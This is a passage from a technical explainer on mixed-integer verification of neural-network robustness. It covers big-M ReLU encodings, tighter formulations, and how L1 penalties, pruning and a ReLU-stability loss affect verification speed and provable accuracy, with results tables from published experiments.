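Symmetric bounds were by far the most damaging. In this version, Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, as three of the four earlier MILP verifiers had done. In the worked example, neuron 2's lower bound would change from −0.2 to −0.6, while its upper bound would stay at 0.6. The area of its triangle would triple, from 0.06 to 0.18, and the relaxation's bound on the margin would fall from −0.05 to −0.15. A verifier that kept only M could also fail to identify a stable neuron, since bounds of 0.1 and 0.9 would become −0.9 and 0.9.

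Almost all of the 4,598 seconds went into computing bounds rather than the final search. This is probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the encodings of earlier ones. If those encodings are loose, the bounds on later neurons are loose too, and fewer of those neurons can be eliminated early.

The ablation is an indirect comparison with earlier verifiers because none of them had publicly available code. It also covers only one network, which was unusually easy to verify. For more than 95% of the images, the full verifier reached an answer without splitting on any binary variable. The sizes of the effects could be quite different on a network where most images need a long search.

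Solve time also depended on the solver. The times in the table are for Gurobi. On the same network, the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 18.9 and 35.8 seconds per image, and GLPK timed out on almost 4% of images.

### Where the encoding is loose

For a single neuron whose pre-activation can take any value between l and u, no other encoding has a tighter relaxation. Salman and colleagues prove that the best convex relaxation of a neuron is the smallest convex region that contains its graph, which for a ReLU is the triangle. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the encoding is also ideal, a stronger property meaning that every corner of the relaxed region has a equal to 0 or 1. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so a problem containing only this neuron would never need a split.

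But z is a weighted sum of inputs that each have their own bounds, and the triangle does not account for those bounds. In the worked example, the relaxation was loose at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.2, where z₂ is 0.2, in the middle of its range, and the triangle allows outputs well above the ReLU. This input is a corner of the box, so no mixture of other inputs in the box can produce it, and a convex relaxation need not allow any output there but the true one.

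An extra inequality removes the slack:

h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.4 + 0.2a.

It holds in both cases. If a = 0, then h₂ is 0 and x₁ − 0.4 is never negative. If a = 1, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most x₁ − 0.2 because x₂ is at least 0.2. Adding this inequality to h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 0.2(1 − a) makes a cancel out and leaves

h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂/2 − 0.1.

The margin is then at least 1.5x₂ − 0.25, which is at least 0.05. So the relaxation alone proves robustness, and the solver never has to split on neuron 2. The solver does not always have to split on an unstable neuron, even though the program needs a binary variable for it.

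The slack can be much larger when a neuron has many inputs. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a neuron that adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ. If half of the inputs are γ and the other half are −γ, the sum and the output are both 0. This point is a corner of the input box, so the tightest convex relaxation allows only 0, but the big-M relaxation allows any output up to γn/2. For 100 inputs between −1 and 1, that upper limit is 50.

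### Stronger formulations and what they cost

Giving the program separate copies of a neuron's inputs for the active and inactive cases can produce the tightest relaxation for the neuron together with its inputs. This extended formulation is ideal but large, because every neuron needs its own copy of the previous layer. For a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formulas from Anderson and colleagues give 1,084 continuous variables for the big-M encoding and 99,484 for the extended one.

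Anderson and colleagues found an equally tight formulation that needs no additional variables. For each input i, let sᵢ be the smallest value that wᵢxᵢ can take and tᵢ the largest, and let b be the neuron's bias. Choose any set I of inputs. Then

h ≤ Σ (wᵢxᵢ − sᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ tᵢ)·a,

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over all the others. If I contains every input, this is the big-M inequality h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with l taken from interval arithmetic. If I is empty, it is h ≤ u·a. The choices in between supply the missing inequalities, and the one that settled the worked example has only x₁ in I.

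A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ such sets, so listing every inequality is practical only for the smallest neurons. Finding the inequality that a given relaxed solution violates most takes time proportional to n. For each input, the solver compares wᵢxᵢ − sᵢ(1 − a) with tᵢa and puts the input in I if the first is smaller. The solver can therefore start from the big-M encoding and add inequalities, called cuts, only as it needs them.

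Anderson and colleagues tested these cuts on two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 692 ReLUs each. One was trained in the standard way and the other with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss and so pushes the weights towards zero. The researchers gave Gurobi 100 problems per network at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The times below are shifted geometric means, which are averages that give less weight to extreme values.

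| Formulation | Standard training | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |
| Big-M with Gurobi's default cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Extended | 890 s | 1,120 s |

On the network with standard training, plain big-M ran out of time on 79 of the 100 problems, so its average solve time is an underestimate. The extended formulation ran out of time on 19. On the other network, it did worse than big-M, seemingly because its larger size slowed the solver more than its tightness helped.

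Bounds proved 27.8% of the ReLUs stable in the network with standard training and 73.1% in the one trained with the L1 penalty. The new cuts made solving much faster on both, so stable neurons and stronger formulations seem to complement each other. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stability, because the penalty also changed the weights in other ways. The solver also had to find the exact optimum in these experiments, while a robustness proof only needs the sign of the margin.

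In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) seek a compromise between size and tightness by dividing a neuron's inputs into groups and treating the weighted sum of each group as a single input. Using one group gives the big-M encoding, and using one group per input gives the tightest possible relaxation for that neuron. Splitting a group always tightens the relaxation, but each group adds a variable.

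Tsay and colleagues report that, across three kinds of task including verification, their formulations solved 25% more problems than big-M within an hour and were 2.2 times as fast on average on the problems solved. Splitting the inputs into a small number of groups usually worked best. In their eight verification settings, big-M solved 451 problems in total, compared with 552 for the formulation using two groups and 470 for the one using four. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.01, big-M solved 40 problems, compared with 72 using two groups and 35 using four. They got good results from groups of equal size containing similar weights, but plain big-M did better when the groups were badly chosen and the bounds were tight.

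Incomplete verifiers can also use the tighter relaxation, without binary variables. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* added the corresponding inequalities to the usual triangle-based linear programs. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, this raised the number of images verified from 201 to 429 and the average time per image from 50.5 to 136.7 seconds. An attack failed to find an adversarial example for 842 images, so many were still undecided. A fast propagation method that used one of the new inequalities per neuron verified 279 images at 8.7 seconds per image, which was more images in less time than the triangle-based linear program.

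### Why a perfect encoding of each neuron is not enough

Even if every neuron has an ideal formulation, the network as a whole usually doesn't. In the earlier example with two copies of max(0, x), the next layer's pre-activation is always 0.8, but the linear program only gives a lower bound of 0.13. This is because at x = 0 the relaxation lets one copy output 0 while the other outputs 0.67. Each copy has a single input, so its big-M encoding is already ideal, and no improvement to the encoding of either neuron alone can rule this out.

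In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe the same problem in general terms, explaining that the relaxation can mix incompatible on-off patterns, of which there are exponentially many. They note that this may make the extended formulation do worse in practice, although it is stronger in theory. According to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, the big-M encoding remains popular in 2026 because it is simple.

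Vidal and Ferry put the practical limit of mixed-integer formulations at a few thousand ReLUs, and the leading verifiers now combine fast bound propagation with branch and bound instead. Yet Tjeng and colleagues applied the big-M encoding to a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and ran out of time on only 0.31% of test images. Their bounds left an average of 1,906 neurons unstable, so the program to be solved was far smaller than the network. However, the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images, and those images needed no robustness proof.

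## What weight sparsity does for verification

A stable neuron simplifies the mixed-integer program by removing a binary variable, while a zero weight removes a term from the equations that link one layer to the next. Zero weights may also make neurons stable, but that is a separate effect, and many experiments on sparsity change both the number of zero weights and the number of stable neurons.

### Zero weights, removed neurons and rarely active neurons

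Researchers usually produce weight sparsity by pruning, which deletes weights (often the smallest) from a trained network, or by adding an L1 penalty during training. All the neurons remain, and each unstable one still needs its binary variable.

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or, in a convolutional network, whole channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the image. Removing a neuron deletes every weight into and out of it, along with its ReLU and any binary variable for that ReLU.

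A rarely active neuron outputs zero for most inputs, but its weights may all be large, and it is unstable around any image where a small change can switch it on. The ReLU pruning of Xiao and colleagues removes such neurons regardless of the size of their weights.

### Three ways that zero weights could help

The most direct benefit of weight sparsity is a smaller program. Each zero weight removes a term from an equation, and if all the weights leaving a neuron or a pixel are zero, its variable disappears too. This shrinks every linear program the verifier solves, both in the search and in computing bounds.

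Zeroing tiny weights may also make the arithmetic more reliable. Solvers round numbers and accept small violations of each constraint. When the coefficients range over many orders of magnitude, rounding errors matter more, and the solver may need extra work to control them. Tjeng and colleagues expected sparse networks to be faster to verify for these two reasons: program size and numerical conditioning.

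Zero weights can also narrow the bounds, because the width of a neuron's range under interval arithmetic is the sum of each weight's absolute value times the width of its input. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each with a range of width 0.2. Twenty of its weights have size 0.2 and the other 80 have size 0.02, and its pre-activation at the centre of the region is 0.5. The width is

0.2 × (20 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.02) = 1.12,

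so the bounds are −0.06 and 1.06, and the neuron is unstable. Without the 80 small weights, the width is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If the centre stays at 0.5, the bounds become 0.1 and 0.9, and the neuron is stably active.

The condition on the centre matters because deleting weights usually shifts it. If the inputs are all around 0.5 and the small weights have random signs, their combined contribution at the centre is typically about 0.09 in either direction. The pruned neuron is stable only if its centre is at least 0.4, so a downward shift of that size would barely leave it stable, and a slightly larger one could make it unstable again. In the first layer, where interval bounds are exact, the original neuron does switch between active and inactive within the region. Pruning therefore produces a different network and does not tighten the verifier's bounds on the original.

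In the example, the width falls to 71% of its original value. If the same happened in three successive layers and all the neurons were active, the ranges in the third layer would be 36% as wide as before.

The width of a neuron's range depends on the total size of its weights (their L1 norm), and the number of zeros has no effect of its own. A neuron with 100 weights of size 0.04 has the same total as one with 20 weights of size 0.2 and 80 zeros, so their ranges are equally wide, even though the second gives the solver a fifth as many terms. A training method that shrinks weights without making any of them zero could therefore tighten the bounds without reducing the size of the solver's program.

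### Zeroing the small weights of a trained network

Tjeng and colleagues tested sparsity on an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, which other researchers had trained to minimise a proved bound on its worst-case error. It was the slowest of their five MNIST networks to verify at ε = 0.1. The verifier's bounds left an average of 298 neurons unstable and ruled out none of the wrong labels.

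Many of the network's weights were close to zero. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest ones in each layer to zero and scaled up the rest to keep the layer's L1 norm unchanged, without retraining the network. In the table, adversarial error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies somewhere in the input region. The lower bound counts the images for which the verifier found an error, and the upper bound also includes those on which it reached its time limit of 1,200 seconds.

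| First-layer weights zeroed | Output-layer weights zeroed | Test error | Adversarial error, lower bound | Adversarial error, upper bound | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4.18% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 312.4 s | 16.45% |
| 50% | 25% | 4.22% | 14.60% | 25.25% | 196.0 s | 10.65% |
| 80% | 25% | 4.22% | 15.03% | 18.26% | 69.7 s | 3.23% |
| 90% | 25% | 4.93% | 17.97% | 18.76% | 22.2 s | 0.79% |

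With 90% of the first-layer weights removed, the verifier ran 14 times as fast. This left about 39,000 of the layer's 392,000 weights, or 78 per neuron on average. The share of images proved robust rose from 69.2% to 81.2%, but was slightly higher (81.7%) with 80% of the weights removed.

The rise in the lower bound from 14.4% to 18.0% suggests that the network also became less robust, but part of the rise could come from better verification. When fewer images time out, the verifier can find more of the adversarial examples that exist. Tjeng and colleagues think it likely that the true error rose significantly between the last two rows. The ranges for those rows, 15.03–18.26% and 17.97–18.76%, overlap slightly, but a rise is still more probable. The test error, which doesn't depend on the verifier, also increased between those rows.

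This experiment can't separate the three mechanisms. Keeping the L1 norm constant doesn't rule out narrower bounds as an explanation, even though the total width of the first-layer ranges stays about the same. Scaling up a neuron's weights also scales up its pre-activation, apart from the bias, so the range moves further from zero as it widens, and some neurons could therefore have become stable. This may also be why leaving out the rescaling made no appreciable difference to verification times. A count of unstable neurons in the sparse versions would help separate the mechanisms, but the published results don't include one.

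### Adding an L1 penalty during training

Tjeng and colleagues suggested that a more principled method, such as an L1 penalty during training, might make networks easier to verify with less loss of robustness. Xiao and colleagues then combined an L1 penalty with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it.

They argue that adversarial training itself favours small L1 norms. For a linear classifier, the smallest margin over a box of radius ε is the margin at the center minus ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Training therefore has to keep this norm small to do well on attacked images, and an L1 penalty reduces it directly. L1 penalties tend to produce exact zeros because they push small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, whereas the push from a penalty on squared weights weakens as a weight shrinks.

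Adversarial training and a separate penalty on the norm are not quite equivalent, even for a linear classifier. In adversarial training, the norm is part of the margin, so the pressure to shrink the weights fades for images that the network already classifies by a wide margin, while a separate penalty continues to apply it. For networks with ReLUs, the formula no longer holds exactly, and the argument is supported by Xiao and colleagues' observation that many layers were sparse in adversarially trained networks, both their own and others'.

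Adversarial training alone did not make the weights sparse enough for fast verification. Xiao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, adding an L1 penalty as strong as they could make it without hurting test accuracy. They also set every weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. In the table, build time is mostly time spent computing bounds, and solve time is the time spent on the search that follows.

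| Training | Test accuracy | PGD accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable neurons | Build time | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| With L1 penalty | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
| With L1 penalty and small weights zeroed | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 19 s | 11.7 s |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the other two because it covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, while the others cover all 10,000 test images with a limit of 120 seconds each. The longer limit favours the first network on the share of images proved robust, yet that network still reached only 19%. The longer limit also raises its average solve time, which exaggerates the speedup from the L1 penalty. The table implies a factor of 135, but with a 120-second limit the first network's average could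 not have exceeded 120 seconds, so the penalty would have cut it by a factor of at most 5.5.

Even so, the improvement in provable accuracy is far too large to be an artefact of the small sample, and test accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points. PGD accuracy rose slightly, so there is no sign that the networks became less robust.

Xiao and colleagues attribute these results to weight sparsity alone, but by their own counts the L1 penalty also reduced the number of unstable neurons by two-thirds, from 1,518 to 505. Most of the gain in provable accuracy came at this step, so it could be due to greater stability, smaller programs or both.

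Zeroing the small weights is a much cleaner test because it left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged. Build time still fell by three-quarters and solve time by almost half. The gain probably came from smaller and better-conditioned programs, although slightly narrower ranges for the remaining unstable neurons could have contributed. Time-outs dropped from 13.8% of images to 5.8%, which accounts for 9.6 of the 10.3 seconds of solve time saved per image if each time-out is counted as 120 seconds.

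In contrast, when Xiao and colleagues then removed neurons with ReLU pruning, the number of unstable neurons fell from 503 to 278 and the solve time fell from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds.

### Whether sparse weights make neurons stable

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, object that sparse weights don't necessarily give stable neurons, especially in convolutional networks. In the earlier example, if the neuron's pre-activation at the centre were 0.3, deleting the 80 small weights would narrow its range from [−0.26, 0.86] to [−0.1, 0.7], which still includes zero, so the neuron would still be unstable. A plausible reason convolutional networks are harder is that each filter applies the same weights at many positions. The range is about equally wide at every position, but its centre depends on the local patch of the image, and some patches will put it near zero however few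 weights the filter has.

Some of their own results fit the objection. They replaced half of the ReLUs in a CIFAR-10 network with linear functions, a method called grafting, and then added each of Xiao and colleagues' two sparsity steps separately.

| Network | Unstable neurons | Test accuracy | PGD accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grafted | 5.36% | 74.08% | 58.76% | 50.40% |
| Grafted, with L1 penalty | 5.83% | 76.31% | 61.10% | 51.90% |
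| Grafted, with small weights zeroed | 5.88% | 76.29% | 60.85% | 52.50% |

Both steps raised provable accuracy, although the share of unstable neurons also rose. Test accuracy and PGD accuracy improved by about two points each, so the simplest explanation is that the networks became better classifiers. Smaller linear programs can't explain the gain, because the verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation instead. The gains in provable accuracy are also small, at 15 and 21 images out of 1,000.

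In fully connected networks, by contrast, there is good evidence that L1 training produces stable neurons. The evidence comes from research on exact compression, which shrinks a network without changing its output for any valid input. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam used an L1 penalty in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) to induce neurons that are stable over the whole input domain, then removed those that were always inactive. For MNIST, that domain contains every possible setting of the 784 pixels.

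An always-active neuron passes on a weighted sum that other neurons can sometimes compute instead. If every neuron in a layer is stable, it may be possible to remove the layer.

The difficulty is finding these neurons, because two inputs can show that a neuron is unstable but a proof of stability has to cover every input. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, use this asymmetry in a method that handles all neurons together:

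1. Run the training set through the network and record which neurons have been on and which have been off.
2. Use a mixed-integer program to search for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state not yet seen.
3. Update the record and repeat the search.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no such input exists. Every neuron seen in only one state is then stable.

On CIFAR-10 networks, Serra and colleagues achieved a median 183-fold speed-up over their 2020 method. This speed-up let them study networks with up to five hidden layers of 100 neurons or two of 800.

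Without an L1 penalty, almost no exact compression was possible. With a penalty mild enough to leave accuracy unchanged, exact compression could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large MNIST networks, and up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 networks. Some amount of L1 penalty improved accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, and in 14 of those 17 the more accurate networks were also compressible.

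These results measure only stability, not how long a robustness proof takes. The solver proves each neuron stable, so the effect can't come from looser or tighter bounds. The results also fit the arithmetic of the previous example. When a neuron's incoming weights are small in total, its bias can fix its sign for every possible input. The two networks that Anderson and colleagues compared showed a similar pattern near individual images, with far more provably stable neurons after L1 training. But an L1 penalty reduces the total size of the weights as well as creating zeros, so neither result shows that the zeros themselves are responsible.

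Serra and colleagues also found that the size of a weight is a poor guide to whether it matters. Exact compression removes inactive neurons and their connections without changing the network's output. Some of these connections had weights so large that ordinary pruning by size would have kept them until 99% of all weights were gone. If pruning by size had deleted the same total number of connections, it would have missed 18% of these on average and deleted others that affect the output.

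Exact compression also took considerably longer with stronger L1 penalties, probably because more neurons were stable and proving stability is the slow part. Serra and colleagues therefore tried skipping the proof and treating every neuron that stayed in one state on the training set as stable. This selected 32% of neurons in MNIST networks and 41% in CIFAR-10 networks, and only about 1% of them changed state on the test set. The approximation may be good enough for compression, but not for a robustness proof.

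### Pruning and certified accuracy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, ran a broader test with a more modern verifier. They trained seven-layer convolutional networks and repeatedly removed the smallest fifth of the remaining convolutional weights. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained again. After 16 rounds, about 3% of the weights were left. They then checked 200 test images per network with the verifier from *Beta-CROWN*, allowing 300 seconds per image.

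They compared this with other pruning methods, including *HYDRA* (2020), which learns which weights to delete by minimising a robustness loss, and a structured method that removes whole channels. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. Certified training minimises a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Training | Pruning | Share kept | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Proved robust | Time per image |
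|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | none | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 s |
| Adversarial | smallest weights | 3% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 s |
| Adversarial | *HYDRA* | 3% | 60.4% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 132 s |
| Adversarial | channels | 35% | 56.9% | 49.6% | 26.0% | 73 s |
| Certified | none | 100% | 54.1% | – | 43.0% | 6.7 s |
| Certified | smallest weights | 13% | 61.0% | – | 50.1% | 6.7 s |
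| Certified | *HYDRA* | 11% | 60.5% | – | 48.3% | 8.8 s |
| Certified | channels | 79% | 59.2% | – | 47.5% | 5.7 s |

After adversarial training, pruning the smallest weights raised provable accuracy by 22 points but lowered test accuracy by 20. Accuracy under attack, an upper bound on true robustness, fell by 13 points. Provable accuracy was still far below what certified training achieved without any pruning.

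Li and colleagues attribute the gain to narrower intervals and fewer unstable neurons, and found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as they removed more weights. They also attribute the loss of accuracy to this fall, because a network with too few unstable neurons is too close to linear. The gain doesn't come from smaller linear programs, because *Beta-CROWN* propagates bounds with matrix operations on graphics processors. These operations normally take as long for a zero as for any other number, so scattered zeros don't speed up the individual steps, although removing whole channels does. In a separate test with a faster incomplete verifier, each removal of about 30% of the channels cut verification time by about half after certified training and by 60–80% after adversarial training.

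The results for certified training look better. When Li and colleagues removed the smallest weights, test accuracy and provable accuracy both rose by about seven points, but verification time per image didn't change. Verification was already fast, so pruning seems to have helped mainly by producing a better classifier. At ε = 8/255, pruning raised provable accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8% and lowered test accuracy from 36.1% to 35.0%.

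The way Li and colleagues chose their results probably overstates the benefit of pruning somewhat. They verified the network from every round on 200 images and reported the one with the highest provable accuracy on those same images. Each image accounts for half a percentage point. They averaged results for certified training over five random seeds but ran adversarial training only once.

The training schedule also matters. Li and colleagues reran the original *HYDRA* experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, pruning the network once and then training it further without a reset. An incomplete verifier proved 49.0% of images robust for the full network. With 10% of the weights left, it proved 48.6% for *HYDRA* and 49.5% when the smallest weights were removed instead. With 1% left, the figures were 44.1% and 47.5%. Removing 90% of the weights barely changed the result here, and pruning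 improved on the full network by at most half a percentage point.

Retraining also complicates the argument from interval widths. Deleting weights can only reduce the L1 norm, but the remaining weights may grow during further training. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning, where a network chooses an agent's actions. Pruning alone never worsens certified robustness in that setting, because it lowers a bound on how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its input. The guarantee doesn't extend to pruning combined with training, since gradient updates can enlarge the weights again.

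The theorem covers pruning's effect on bounds but not on performance. A network whose weights are all zero never responds to an attack, but it is useless. In the simulated robot task hopper, robustness improved until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which the loss of ordinary performance outweighed the benefit. In walker2d, robustness collapsed beyond 50%, while in halfcheetah, ordinary performance held up to about 70%. Pruning a classifier can similarly shrink both the margin at the original image and the amount by which an attack can reduce that margin.

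Removing neurons affects instability more directly than removing weights. Chen and colleagues adapted *HYDRA* to select neurons instead of weights and removed half of the neurons in a CIFAR-10 network. The share of unstable neurons fell from 15.9% to 6.3% and provable accuracy rose from 37.4% to 44.4%, but test accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 73.0%.

### Searching a pruned copy for counterexamples

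Pruning before verification only makes sense if one is willing to use the pruned network. A proof about the pruned network does not guarantee anything about the original, since even small changes to the weights can create an adversarial example. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, consider the case where the original network is fixed and use a pruned copy only to look for counterexamples.

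Their method uses Gurobi to solve the mixed-integer program for the pruned copy. Whenever the solver finds an input that the copy misclassifies, the method runs that input through the original network, which takes almost no time. If the original misclassifies it too, the search ends. If the solver finds no such input, the original's robustness remains unknown, even if the solver has proved the copy robust.

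Pham and colleagues tested this on 160 problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The networks had two or four hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and the time limit was 300 seconds. The table shows how often searching the copy was faster than searching the original, when they did not retrain the copy after pruning.

| Share pruned | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
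| Individual weights | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
| Whole neurons | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |

At high pruning rates, some of the pruned copies were hardly better than random guessing, yet they still led to adversarial examples for the original network. When Pham and colleagues removed 90% or more of the individual weights, retraining the copies made the search somewhat more successful. With retraining time included, however, searching the original directly was generally faster.

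Removing neurons also removes binary variables, while removing individual weights leaves each neuron in place. Yet removing neurons did better only up to a rate of 50%, and it led to more time-outs at all rates, which suggests that the number of binary variables isn't all that matters. This may be partly because a copy with missing neurons resembles the original less closely, so its adversarial examples transfer less often. The speed of the program and the quality of the copy both affect the figures in the two rows, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

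Pham and colleagues cite an earlier study of optimisation over neural networks for automated planning, in which removing about 20% of a network's parameters also significantly reduced solving time. In that study, as in the experiments of Tjeng and Xiao, the sparse network is the one in use, so the solver's answer applies to it directly.

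## Training networks to have stable neurons: the 2018 experiment

Xiao and colleagues first used an L1 penalty and weight pruning to make their MNIST network at ε = 0.1 much easier to verify, but about 500 of its neurons were still unstable around a typical image. Neither method penalizes instability directly, so their main experiment added a loss term that does, which they call the RS loss (for ReLU stability).

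### The RS loss

Gradient descent can't train neurons to be stable by rewarding sign(u) · sign(l), where l and u are the computed lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation. This product is 1 when the bounds have the same sign and −1 when the neuron is unstable. Gradient descent changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, but the product is flat except for a jump where a bound crosses zero, so a small change to the weights almost never changes it. For example, a neuron with l = −0.01 gets the same value as one with l = −100 and the same u.

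Xiao and colleagues therefore use a smooth substitute. For each neuron, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. They sum this over all neurons, multiply it by a weight that sets its strength, and add it to the training loss. The table shows the penalty for several pairs of bounds. The slope is the rate at which the penalty falls as the product u·l rises.

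| l | u | u·l | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.91 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.76 | 0.42 |
| −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.72 | 0.49 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | −4 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| −2 | 5 | −10 | 1.000 | 0.00000006 |

The penalty changes smoothly where u·l = 0, the point at which a neuron becomes stable. A neuron that has just become stable still gets some push away from zero, which leaves a margin of safety. A slightly unstable neuron scores almost as well as a stable one, so the penalty only approximates a count of unstable neurons. Because u·l is −2 times the area of the triangle in the neuron's linear relaxation, the penalty also rewards a tighter relaxation in neurons that remain unstable.

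### From the bounds to the weights

For an unstable neuron, gradient descent on the penalty raises l and lowers u. The push on each bound is the slope times the absolute value of the other bound, so the bound closer to zero moves more. With bounds of −0.1 and 2, for example, the push on l is 20 times as strong as the push on u. The penalty therefore pushes the neuron towards the nearer stable state.

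Training changes the bounds by adjusting the weights and biases that determine them, so it needs to calculate how the bounds depend on those parameters. This is easy with interval arithmetic, which consists of matrix multiplications that training software can already differentiate. The linear programs that an exact verifier uses give tighter bounds, but using them would mean solving two per neuron at every training step.

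Neuron 2 from the earlier worked example illustrates the effect of one step. Its pre-activation is x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6, so its bounds are −0.2 and 0.6. The lower bound combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, and the upper bound does the opposite. Applying the chain rule to these bounds gives the direction in which to change each parameter. After one very large step (step size 1), the bias rises from 0 to 0.20, the weight on x₁ from 1 to 1.04, and the weight on x₂ from −1 to −0.84. The bounds become 0.11 and 0.86, both positive, so the neuron is stably active.

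In a deep network, the gradient also reaches earlier layers, because the ranges there determine how wide the ranges in later layers are. The ordinary training loss still penalizes any change that harms classification.

Interval arithmetic can overcount unstable neurons, so the penalty also applies to some stable ones. Xiao and colleagues accept that this may cause unnecessary regularisation.

### Where the penalty has little effect

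The penalty's slope is largest at u·l = −1 and almost zero for very unstable neurons. With bounds of −2 and 5, the gradient with respect to l is about three million times smaller than with bounds of −1 and 1. The penalty is high for such a neuron, but training on it does almost nothing to make the neuron stable.

This is probably one reason the RS loss works best alongside methods that narrow the bounds, such as an L1 penalty. In a 2026 test on networks that imitate mathematical functions, the RS loss was also less effective than a penalty based on the distance to stability. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* suggests that the RS loss's weaker gradient is the cause.

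The product also depends on the scale of the neuron's values. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But it changes bounds of −2 and 5 to −0.2 and 0.5, which lowers the penalty from 1.00 to −0.72 even though the neuron is just as unstable as before. An L1 penalty discourages this rescaling because it penalizes the larger outgoing weights.

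### The control network and ReLU pruning

To isolate the effect of the RS loss, Xiao and colleagues trained two networks for each dataset and ε. The control used adversarial training, the L1 penalty, the removal of small weights, and ReLU pruning. The other used all of these plus the RS loss.

ReLU pruning makes a neuron linear if it is in the same state for more than 90% of the training images. If the state were the same for all of them, this wouldn't change the network's outputs on those images. Xiao and colleagues chose the 90% threshold after checking on an adversarially trained MNIST network that removing such ReLUs didn't reduce accuracy, with or without an attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, ReLU pruning raised provable accuracy from 89.13% to 91.58% and lowered test accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

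ReLU pruning takes the ReLUs that seldom switch between active and inactive from one image to another and makes them linear for every input. The RS loss instead discourages switching within the small box around each image, so a neuron can still be active for one digit and inactive for another.

Both networks had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, for a total of about 4,800 ReLUs on MNIST and 6,200 on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues trained for 70 passes through the data on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10, and gradually strengthened the attack during the first half of training. To save time on CIFAR-10, they used the RS loss only in the last 20% of training. They tuned the penalty weight for each setting, and the weight for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was about 17 times the one for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

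The experiment used Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, which computed bounds with linear programs and searched for at most 120 seconds per image.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives the results for all 10,000 test images in each setting.

| Setting | Network | Test accuracy | PGD accuracy | Proved robust | Unstable neurons | Build time | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
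| MNIST, 0.1 | control | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.43 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | RS loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 5.0 s | 0.49 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | control | 98.40% | 93.14% | 86.45% | 198 | 7.2 s | 9.41 s |
| MNIST, 0.2 | RS loss | 98.10% | 93.14% | 89.79% | 108 | 4.4 s | 1.13 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | control | 97.75% | 91.64% | 77.99% | 161 | 5.1 s | 11.80 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | RS loss | 97.33% | 92.05% | 80.68% | 102 | 4.3 s | 2.78 s |
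| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | control | 64.64% | 51.58% | 45.53% | 360 | 66.4 s | 21.75 s |
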